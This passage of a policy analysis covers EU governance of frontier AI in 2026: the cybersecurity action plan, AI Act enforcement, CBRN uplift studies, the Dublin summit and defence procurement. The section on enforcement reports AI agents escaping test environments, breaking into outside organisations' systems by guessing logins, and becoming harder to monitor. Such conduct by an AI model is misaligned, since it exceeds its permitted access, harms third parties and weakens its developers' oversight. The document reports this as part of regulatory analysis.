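In the longer term, the Commission aimed to reduce dependence by developing frontier models in Europe. It was working with France and Germany on a European Frontier AI Initiative, which would pursue ambitious research, attract specialists and support spin-off companies. It had also awarded time on the EU's supercomputers to the EUROPA consortium, which planned an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages.

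The Commission estimated that Europe would need to invest hundreds of billions of euros, most of it private. The €200 million and €100 million mentioned in the plan together equal 0.15 per cent of €200 billion, and much of that money is for cybersecurity tools, not frontier models. To attract private capital, the Commission was discussing a new public investment fund with governments and the European Investment Bank Group, but it gave no amount or starting date for the fund.

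The Commission used the plan's strongest language here, warning that Europe would remain "a vulnerable user" of foreign systems that others could switch off. The American order of June had just shown that this danger was real, although the Commission had begun discussions on the fund before the order was issued.

### The working group on defence systems

The Commission also promised a working group to examine the security risks of deploying frontier models in defence and in critical systems with both civilian and military uses. The group would include ENISA, the member states and the European Defence Agency, which helps governments develop military capabilities together.

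If an army uses an American frontier model to plan the movement of fuel and ammunition, the supplier might cut off the service, an enemy might feed the system false information, or confidential data might leak. The AI Act covers the underlying commercial model but not the army's planning system. No single regulator supervises both, but a group that brings together defence officials and the Commission could discuss them.

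The promised group gave defence ministries a clearer opening to discuss frontier models than the 2025 white paper had. But the Commission did not make the group one of its nine key actions, set a deadline or say whether the group would produce standards, advice or purchasing plans. The plan promises the group in a paragraph about funding European capabilities. The group's stated subject is the safety of models that armed forces use, so it would not necessarily examine whether a terrorist could misuse a model sold to the public.

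The Commission separately promised closer exchanges with NATO on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI in cyberspace.

### Which officials received the plan

The Council's secretariat prepared the plan for national delegations on 9 July. The codes on its cover page show that it concerned more than digital ministries. They include codes for cybersecurity, home affairs, internal security, foreign relations and telecommunications, as well as COPS, which stands for the Political and Security Committee, where ambassadors deal with foreign and defence policy.

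The list omits the usual codes for civil protection and for economic and financial affairs. The second omission is surprising because finance ministers were among the first to ask for access to Mythos. They may have received the plan by another route.

Circulation of the plan does not show that interior ministries endorsed it, because the secretariat routinely forwards Commission documents and a ministry can file one without reading it. Showing that a ministry supported the plan would require a Council text, a budget decision or a national programme that took up the plan's proposals.

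### Progress by early December

Most of the plan's deadlines ran until the end of December. ENISA's July recommendations were an early contribution to the guidance in Key Action 4, though the agency wrote them before the plan appeared. ENISA had been testing Mythos 5 since September, after its own talks with Anthropic.

On 16 November the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, researchers and civil society, about the plan. The AI Board met two days later. Uuk reports that national representatives discussed AI literacy, market surveillance and prohibited practices, among other subjects, but does not mention the plan, which may have come up during a general review of technological developments. The Commission last updated its summary page, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 November. The page still described the Blueprint,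 the testing platform and the Grand Challenge as future work, though that wording may date from July.

Critics noticed the plan's lack of force on the day it appeared. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described it as mostly recommendations and said the EU was relying on negotiated access to American models. That is accurate for the instruments on access but less fair to the first pillar as a whole, because the Commission already had binding law to use against dangerous models.

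### The first use of the enforcement powers

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. It sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The requests covered protection against security threats, independent outside testing and monitoring of models after release (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, as Mätzler notes.

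Accidents at the developers soon made these questions more urgent. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details. Soares also reports that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about a May incident involving the software library RubyGems.

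On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He reminded them that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

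The Action Plan concentrates on criminals and hostile states that misuse AI, and does not mention loss of control. In the summer incidents, however, AI agents attacked outside organisations during the developers' own tests. Security officials had good reason to care, since a hacked company suffers similar damage whether the cause is misuse or an accident. But accidents, more than the misuse that advocates of a security framing had stressed, led to the first serious use of the AI Act's powers over frontier models.

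### Can the AI Office act on a model in testing?

The incidents also exposed a legal problem. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and much of its text uses product-law terms such as "placing on the market". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not agreed on how the Office could use its powers before a model's release.

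The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. On this interpretation, a developer that tests a powerful agent in a poorly secured environment may have breached its duties even if no customer has used the model.

The Commission's argument is strongest when the developer later sells the same model in the EU, or when a model already on sale causes the incident. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the reference to development would mean little if the duty began only at release. The argument is weaker for an experimental model that the company never intends to sell, and withdrawal would be a poor remedy because the model would not be on the market.

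Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also pointed out a practical difficulty, which is that a company can say it has shut down the model involved and now uses another. He suggested that regulators clarify which precautions they could require, such as keeping agents off the internet until the company has solved the safety problem. Such precautions would do more to prevent another incident than recalling an old model.

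### Staff and possible investigations

Enforcement also depends on people who can judge what developers tell them. The AI Office's evaluation unit still had only 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 people in late September, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

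Members of Parliament from different parties criticised the Commission. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said in the autumn that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. Brando Benifei thought the AI Office had the legal powers it needed but lacked political backing, money and expertise. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other organisations asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers reported about their models. The planned evaluation capacity could help with this, but only for models whose developers allow testing, whereas the AI Office can demand access.

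On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the companies' replies.

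## Chemical and biological misuse, 2025 and 2026

Advocates of a security framing usually mention cyberattacks and CBRN weapons together, and the Code of Practice requires developers to assess both risks. By December 2026, the cyber argument had helped produce an EU action plan, a German testing institute and months of talks about access to Claude Mythos. The CBRN argument had a much less visible effect on governments, although researchers spent 2025 and 2026 testing whether AI models help people make such weapons.

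### Beginners in a laboratory

Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better someone does with a model than with other public sources, such as a search engine. By early 2025 models already did well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do. But an attacker would also have to act on the answers in a laboratory.

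*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial of laboratory work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

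Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). So few succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect. Its organisers had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but not against a moderate one.

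Participants with models got somewhat further through most of the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no benefit. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

Some readers concluded that practical skill was the main obstacle for beginners. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND by reading participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on a planning stage done entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 participants with models had completed this stage correctly, but according to the notebooks, only 29 then used an approach that could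 have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage might therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent.

That is an upper estimate, since people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Better models will help attackers only slowly if practical skill is the main obstacle, but if bad advice is an important one, each new model may remove part of it.

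### Plans and computer work

Models help beginners more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet.

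The commentary *Novice Uplift?* fairly objects that accuracy rose only from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, a simple ratio nearer 3.4. Even with the models' help, the novices were still wrong about five times out of six. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so a novice who simply relied on the model might have done better.

Most earlier trials covered only biology, but Amazon tested one of its models in all four CBRN fields before release. In the trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans. Some used only a search engine, some used the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

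Amazon counted the model's help as "material" if it improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant margin of at least a tenth of the scoring range. The model's help met this threshold only for radiological weapons. It made no material difference to biological or nuclear plans. For chemical weapons, it gave some help with the operational side of existing plans but none with the science. Amazon then added radiological safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

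Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened. The conclusion also depends on Amazon's definition of "material". If revised plans alone had counted as material, the chemical result might have looked more serious. The Code of Practice lets each developer define its own risk tiers, so another company could run the same study and reach a different conclusion.

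Companies can also choose what to compare a model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the production of one dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The difference was not statistically significant. Such a comparison helps a developer judge how much danger its release would add. But if every developer compared its model only with an existing rival, the total danger could rise considerably without any of them finding a problem.

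### Trained scientists

All four studies tested beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trained biologist might need a model's help with only one step, rather than an explanation of every step.

The suspected cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five of its case studies concerned biological research with both peaceful and military uses, and that Anthropic banned accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build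 biological weapons* called these cases perhaps the most worrying part of the report. None of them involved a Mythos-class model, and Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions.

In these cases, people with relevant skills used commercial models for suspicious work, but the cases do not establish that anyone made a weapon or how much the models helped. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have run controlled trials with PhD-level biologists. In one Anthropic trial, experts with a model did significantly better than those with only the internet, though even their best plans were not fully workable. These trials tested work on paper, and nobody has publicly measured how much models help trained scientists in the laboratory.

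### What became of the EU's CBRN promises

The European Commission made two specific CBRN promises in the Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025. It promised a strategy for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, and it promised to maintain, and possibly expand, the CBRN capabilities of rescEU, the EU's emergency reserve.

The Commission published the Medical Countermeasures Strategy later that year, together with a strategy on stockpiles. Its summary of the two, *EU Stockpiling and Medical Countermeasures Strategies to strengthen crisis readiness*, mentions joint purchases of medicines, ready-to-use laboratories and cooperation between civilian and military authorities. These measures would help after a biological attack, whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot, but they would not prevent attackers from getting help from one.

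On 23 November 2026 the Commission followed up with five roadmaps for developing, buying and storing medical supplies. According to The Brussels Times' *Health emergency blueprints spotlight various EU vulnerabilities* (2026), each uses one threat as a prototype for a wider group. Pandemic influenza represents airborne diseases, and Ebola and related viruses represent diseases that spread by direct contact. The roadmaps also cover chemical threats. This approach makes sense when nobody knows which disease will come next. It could also help with an engineered virus, though it gives health officials little reason to ask where the virus came from.

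The Commission's home-affairs department, DG HOME, treats CBRN as a crime problem. Its July 2026 presentation (DG HOME, 2026) gave examples of people arrested for making the poison ricin, including one in 2017 and another in 2018, years before chatbots were in common use. The presentation also listed a "2026 CBRN Preparedness and Response Action Plan" among EU policies, but a title on a slide does not show that the Commission had adopted the plan or that it covered AI models. The plan would be a natural place to deal with AI, because the department already works on keeping dangerous materials away from criminals.

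Defence ministries have their own CBRN projects. On 17 November 2026 Austria, Croatia, Germany, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia declared that they would explore buying surveillance equipment together through the European Defence Agency. The Brussels Times' *Six EU nations join forces on military tech to cut CBRN risks* (2026) describes drones and sensors that would detect contamination without endangering soldiers. Such equipment is useful protection against an attack, and a ministry can support buying it without taking a position on the AI Act.

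The Biotech Act, proposed by the Commission in December 2025, comes closer to prevention. Its biosecurity provisions would require sellers of certain synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers. This matters for AI because a model can give instructions but cannot supply the material. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from made-to-order DNA. If the seller refused the order, those instructions would be much less useful. The duty would fall on the DNA seller, not the model's developer.

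The AI Office, by contrast, deals directly with what models can do. In 2025 it advertised six contracts, together worth about €9 million, for outside help with assessing systemic risks. One was for modelling CBRN risks and testing AI models for them, and another covered cyber offence, so the two kinds of misuse had similar standing within the Office.

| Measure | Who handles it | Connection with AI models |
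|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Union Strategy, March 2025 | Commission and High Representative | None |
| Medical Countermeasures Strategy and roadmaps, 2025 and 2026 | The Commission's health emergency authority, HERA | Outside their main subject, medical supplies |
| Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | The Commission's health department | Indirect, through checks on sales of synthetic DNA |
| Joint purchase of CBRN surveillance equipment, November 2026 | Defence ministries and the European Defence Agency | Outside its main subject, detection |
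| Contracts for assessing CBRN risk, 2025 | AI Office, in the digital department | Direct |
| Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI, July 2026 | Commission and ENISA | Direct for hacking, but only two brief references to biology |

### A footnote in the Action Plan

The European Commission mentioned biology in a footnote to its July 2026 Action Plan, as one example of another field where general-purpose models were improving and people could misuse them. In the main text, it said the planned evaluation capacity would improve understanding of risks in cybersecurity, "but also in biotech and other areas". The Commission naturally concentrated on hacking because the plan was about cybersecurity, but it published no equivalent plan on biology and AI.

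Germany has also left open whether the second phase of its AI Safety and Security Institute will cover CBRN risks, although Pralle and colleagues note that outside proposals for the institute include them. Neither of the institute's two founding agencies specialises in biology. Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, has experts on dangerous pathogens, but it belongs to the health ministry, while the digital and interior ministries set up the AI institute. The government would probably need to involve a third ministry to test models properly for biological risks.

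### Why the cyber argument travelled further

The most convincing explanation is that there was no biological equivalent of Mythos. Finance ministers were discussing Mythos within a month, even though there had been no attack, because Anthropic could show old flaws that the model had found and British testers could let it take over a simulated network. A trial in which 5 per cent of beginners succeed is unlikely to cause the same alarm, and biologists cannot safely give a comparable public demonstration.

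Anthropic's September report shows the same difference. Its section on hacking describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and defence bodies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A European interior minister could see who was attacking and what kind of institution was at risk, whereas the biological cases had no identified perpetrators and no known victims. The biological cases also became public two months after the Commission published its Action Plan, so they could not have influenced it.

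The division of work between ministries probably contributed too. The Council secretariat's cover page for the European Commission's *Introducing the Union prevention, preparedness and response plan for health crises* (2025) included codes for health, crisis response, home affairs, political-military affairs and hybrid threats, but not for telecommunications, whose officials handle the AI Act. The Action Plan went to telecommunications and cybersecurity officials, among others, but its cover page has no health code. Home affairs and foreign relations appear on both. Home-affairs officials, who also dealt with biological threats, were therefore well placed to connect them with AI, though the codes do not show why nobody did so more prominently.

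Disputed evidence is a weaker explanation than it seems. Studies disagree about how much models help, and a cautious health ministry could reasonably wait for better studies. But the Commission left AI out of its preparedness strategy almost a year before Hong and colleagues published their trial, so the trial's result cannot have been the reason. Experts also disagreed about Mythos, and ministers still asked for access to it.

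Some governments may have evidence of danger, or work already under way in their ministries, that they cannot make public. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate, and Hong and colleagues had an advisory board consider the risks of publication before they released even a largely negative result. But none of the public documents shows that governments are withholding such evidence or work, and secrecy would not explain why the Commission could discuss AI-enabled hacking openly but gave biology only a footnote.

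The AI Act is weak on specialised biological models, such as the genome language models that worry Pralle and colleagues. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a genome model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9 trillion DNA letters, would need about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if it is a general-purpose model, and one that works only with DNA may not be. The AI Office might therefore be unable to act against some dangerous models, but this does not explain the lack of interest in chatbots, which the Code already covers.

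Ministries also had less to gain from the biological argument. A bank can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its own systems, so finance ministers alarmed by Mythos could ask for access to it. A hospital has no comparable use for a model that can help produce a dangerous virus, although researchers may want one for developing vaccines. The most popular responses to the cyber threat, wider access to models and funding for European ones, therefore offer less protection against biological misuse. Testing models and requiring safeguards would help more, but few ministries asked for those even in response to the cyber threat.

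## Heads of government and defence ministries, autumn 2026

The EU's 27 leaders, who can settle disputes between their ministries, held their first dedicated discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, seven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Half the agenda was about risk and security, but the promises that followed were mostly about investment. Defence ministries showed more interest in acquiring AI than in overseeing it, and the main dispute was whether European forces should use American or European models.

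### The October summit and Ireland's priorities

On 15 and 16 October the European Council (2026) adopted conclusions on competitiveness, Ukraine, Moldova, the EU's next long-term budget, the Middle East, defence and security, migration and enlargement. Its announcement does not list AI as a separate subject. Leaders may have touched on AI under competitiveness or defence, but less than three weeks later the European Council's president, António Costa, invited them to Dublin because "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed".

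Ireland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU from July to December. Carolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*, reported that competitiveness was one of the presidency's three themes. Its programme centred on simpler regulation and included the Digital Omnibus.

The presidency also held its own AI conference on 14 October, under the theme "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". The Irish government's *International AI Summit 2026* describes an event for political leaders, chief executives, investors, innovators and academics. Industry speakers dominated the event, and Carolan found no civil society organisations on the agenda. Campaigners for strict rules on the most dangerous models had little part in Ireland's main AI event, although a government can promote AI and still want such rules.

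### Attacks in the weeks before Dublin

Many new incidents that autumn supported the security argument. Hackers broke into supermarket refrigeration systems in several European countries and raised temperatures in the coolers to 50°C. The attack affected 13 shops in Ireland. Hoax bomb threats disrupted dozens of Ryanair flights, and another hoax forced the Irish broadcaster RTÉ to take its live radio programmes off the air for more than an hour. The Irish government thought the threats against the media were probably part of a coordinated campaign. Officials feared that the wider rise in incidents was linked to Ireland's presidency and the leaders' meetings.

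Carolan does not report that any of these attackers used AI. Emailing a bomb threat does not require a frontier model, so better oversight of AI developers would not have stopped it. These incidents may have made leaders more worried about hybrid attacks (which combine methods such as hacking, sabotage and disinformation) without giving them a reason to think about the AI Act.

ENISA drew a more direct link on 10 November, three days before the meeting. In its latest report, the agency found that AI was "industrialising" cyberattacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026). It also saw opportunities for defenders. These findings fit ENISA's July warning about slow patching, and they support the case for faster patching at least as strongly as the case for stricter duties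 on developers.

### Two speakers and two discussions

Costa invited two outside speakers to Dublin, Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton. Mensch runs the French AI developer Mistral. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Mensch was to talk with leaders about Europe's position in the global AI industry, and Hinton was to join them in discussing safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026).

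The agenda had two parts. Leaders were first to consider how the EU could become a "leading and sovereign player" in AI. They were then to discuss risks, safety and security, and Europe's contribution to international cooperation on governing advanced AI.

| Subject | European Council, 15–16 October | Dublin, 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Type of meeting | Formal, with agreed conclusions | Informal, with statements by individual leaders |
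| Place of AI | Not a listed subject | Main subject, alongside Ukraine |
| Competitiveness | A listed subject | First part of the AI discussion |
| Security | A listed subject, as defence and security | Second part, as the risks of AI |
| Next step on AI | None announced | Another discussion in February 2027 |

The leaders discussed more than hacking and weapons. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) lists cybersecurity, children's rights, fundamental rights, democratic processes, labour markets and market concentration among the subjects. Much of this list overlaps with the concerns of the negotiators who protested in 2025 that the Code of Practice neglected rights and democracy. But the leaders must have had little time for the duties of frontier developers, since they Covered all these subjects in half of a one-day meeting that also dealt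 with Ukraine.

### What leaders promised in Dublin

After the meeting, Costa said Europe needed to adopt AI faster, reduce critical dependencies and raise more public and private investment. He expected the next long-term budget, and especially its proposed European Competitiveness Fund, to play a decisive part. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) also reports the other main statements:

- Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, at a cost of around €30 billion. She estimated that Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion, and promised a financing proposal.
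- French president Emmanuel Macron wanted European AI companies to have computing power, capital and customers in Europe. He and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned a meeting of European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December.
- Costa stressed the importance of supervision and of international cooperation on AI governance. He also wanted AI's effects on society to be a central theme of the EU's 2027 Social Summit.

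Of the leaders, Costa came closest to supporting binding oversight, in his remark about supervision. He may have meant enforcement of the existing AI Act, a future international agreement, or both. Xinhua quotes no leader asking for new duties on developers, and mentions neither CBRN weapons nor the AI Office's staff shortage.

The omission of the AI Office is the most telling. Before the leaders met, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents in which their agents had attacked outside organisations. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentioned these rogue agents as background to the meeting. Heads of government could easily have supported the Office in public, which would have answered Brando Benifei's complaint that it lacked political backing. Some leaders may have offered support in private, but they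 did not include it in the messages they publicised.

Even the investment was uncertain, as leaders agreed more easily on spending money on AI than on where it should come from. Stanciuc reported that the gigafactory plan had stalled because governments disagreed about competitiveness spending in the 2028–2034 budget. The €30 billion is about €4.3 billion for each of the seven centres, and the total would be only 6 per cent of von der Leyen's €500 billion.

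They met again on 26 and 27 November. The European Council (2026) listed the topics as the long-term budget, financing for Ukraine and the leadership of the European Central Bank. The budget talks could affect AI investment, but AI was not a separate item. Heads of government usually hold another summit in mid-December, but according to EconoTimes, Costa had already chosen 5 February 2027 for their return to AI, at Alden Biesen in Belgium.

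### The British test of OpenAI's new models

On 1 December, after leaders had met in Dublin, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, "Zero Energy", without human help. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

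In April the same institute could conclude only that Claude Mythos Preview was able to attack small, weakly defended systems. Zero Energy was a harder target because its designers had strengthened its defences and had not deliberately planted a way in, so both models had to do original security research. The institute thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate the models' hacking abilities as "Critical".

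Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. The testers had switched off the safeguards that an ordinary customer would face. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, whereas a well-run bank would have staff watching for intruders. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test therefore shows what the models can do against a hardened but unguarded network, but it is weaker evidence of how often criminals could succeed with the versions on sale.

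The safeguards matter less once similar models can be downloaded, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. If ENISA's July estimate of how quickly open models catch up also holds here, criminals could have comparable abilities between September and December 2027. The Commission plans to open its evaluation capacity the same year.

### Agreements with Britain and Canada

The EU could learn about such abilities sooner by sharing test results with Britain. The British government made two agreements of this general kind in the autumn, neither with the EU.

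Under the first, announced on 13 October, Britain and Canada will share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) adds that the two governments will exchange good practice in evaluation, explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and work together on technical standards. Their two institutes could divide the testing of a new model, with one testing its hacking ability and the other its safeguards. This would save scarce specialists' time, although the agreement does not oblige developers to supply the model.

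The second was a statement of intent with Norway on 12 November. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. Norway belongs to NATO but not the EU. The statement shows that governments can discuss military uses of AI and model security in one agreement.

The EU held summits with both Canada and Britain that autumn. Its leaders met Canada's in Montreal on 29 and 30 October and agreed a joint statement (European Council, *Joint statement EU-Canada summit, 30 October 2026*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) links to two reports on relations with Canada from around that time, whose headlines mention a digital trade accord, defence cooperation and growing trade. AI security was probably a secondary subject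 at most.

The EU–UK summit followed in Brussels on 20 November. In the opening paragraphs of the Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), leaders referred to shared threats and said they were implementing their Security and Defence Partnership, but did not mention AI. The partnership covers foreign policy, security and defence, so it could be a channel for sharing results like those on Zero Energy. This would especially help the EU, because the AI Office and ENISA have had more trouble than the British institute getting early access to models.

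### What defence ministries paid for

Defence ministers met in the Council on 17 November, four days after Dublin. The Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)* (2026) lists their subjects as the security aspects of relations with China, support for Ukraine, and transatlantic security and defence. Oversight of frontier models was not an announced subject, though AI could have come up under any of the three. A minister might have raised Chinese open models, for example, or the American order that cut off Anthropic's customers in June.

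The EU's newest defence programme is also about acquiring technology. On 12 October the Council adopted AGILE, a €115 million programme for small and medium-sized companies that develop "emerging and disruptive" defence products, according to the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026). A start-up with AI software for detecting drones would be a natural applicant. The programme's stated purpose does not include testing whether a commercial AI model could help an enemy.

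Testing of that kind would not be expensive by military standards. The €100 million that Bitkom wanted for the first two years of Germany's AI security institute is less than AGILE's budget. The small part that defence ministries play in testing frontier models is therefore probably due less to cost than to the responsibility lying elsewhere in government, as it does in Germany and France.

The AI Act gives defence ministries little reason to become involved, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In July the Commission promised a working group on defence systems, which could change this, but the group will address the safety of models that armed forces use, not models sold to the public.

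### The case for American models

Grimm made the strongest public case for giving European forces American frontier models immediately. By Grimm's account, the US National Security Agency already uses Mythos for cyberattacks, other parts of the government use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and American forces used frontier models to help choose targets in the air campaign against Iran. About half of the US defence department's staff, more than a million people, use AI at work. In June 2026, Grimm found no public record of a European military or security agency using frontier AI in its operations.

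A slightly weaker model may be good enough for drafting letters or checking planning applications, because nobody is trying to defeat the official who uses it, but in cyber conflict a small, lasting advantage can decide the outcome. Grimm gives the example of a defender who secures a server with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, while the attacker searches it for weaknesses with Mythos.

The British result from December supports this part of the argument, because it suggests that a force one model generation behind could lack an ability its opponent could use routinely. But the evidence is narrower than Grimm's conclusion, because the test measured hacking and not other military work, such as planning supply routes.

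Grimm also rejects buying European models as a way to help their developers catch up. Mistral's Medium 3.5 performed worse than one of OpenAI's smallest models, GPT-5.4 nano, and cost fourteen times as much. If three large European governments, each spending about $5 billion a year on information technology, each paid Mistral a fifth of that, the company would receive $3 billion a year, only about 6 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. This is a good argument against relying on ordinary government IT budgets, but it is less conclusive about defence, where budgets are far larger and governments often pay to keep a domestic supplier in business.

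Grimm also argues that officials who see only weak models may not take warnings about hacking seriously. According to Grimm's private conversations, European Commission staff were still using GPT-4o in late 2025, and for confidential material they had only outdated versions of Meta's open Llama models. The argument is plausible, although finance ministers became alarmed about Mythos in spring without having used it.

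### The case for European models

Supporters of European models worry most that a supplier or its government will stop cooperating. They would rather have a somewhat weaker model that works throughout a war than a stronger one that might stop working during one. Mensch has argued for rules that would make governments buy European AI, and the Commission's Apply AI Strategy encourages public administrations to adopt it. The French government plans to use Mistral's systems.

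In October 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's space company, throttled the satellite connections of Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said this left civilians more exposed to Russian attack, Carolan reported. European governments looked for a replacement, but the planned European alternative to SpaceX's Starlink network was not expected before 2029. The episode supports both sides of the debate over relying on American suppliers, because dependence on them can lead to deaths in wartime, but an army that refuses the American service may have nothing comparable for years.

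Grimm recognised the danger and proposed a compromise. For ordinary work, governments would buy from several suppliers so that none was indispensable. For national security, American developers would install their models on computing clusters in Europe with no connection to outside networks. European forces would receive each new model a few weeks after its release. Grimm compared this arrangement with Trident, the nuclear programme in which Britain controls its weapons but relies on the United States for maintenance.

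Such a cluster would solve part of the problem. Nobody in the United States could switch off a model already running on a disconnected computer in Germany. But the US government could forbid the installation or stop the updates, and in a field that moves this fast, a model without updates soon falls behind. Grimm published the proposal three days before the American order of 12 June. Britain, the ally in the Trident comparison, then asked for an exemption from that order and was refused.

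A third option is to use open models, which an army can download, run on its own computers and keep using whatever the developer or its government decides. ENISA's estimate implies that these models lag behind the most advanced ones by up to a year, which may be acceptable for logistics but is a serious weakness in cyber operations. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so a defence ministry would have to check them carefully for hidden flaws.

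The reasonable choice therefore depends on the task. The case for American models is strongest in cyber defence, where performance matters most and defenders who lost access would still have their earlier tools. European or open models are easiest to justify where troops would depend on the system every day and could not quickly return to working without it.

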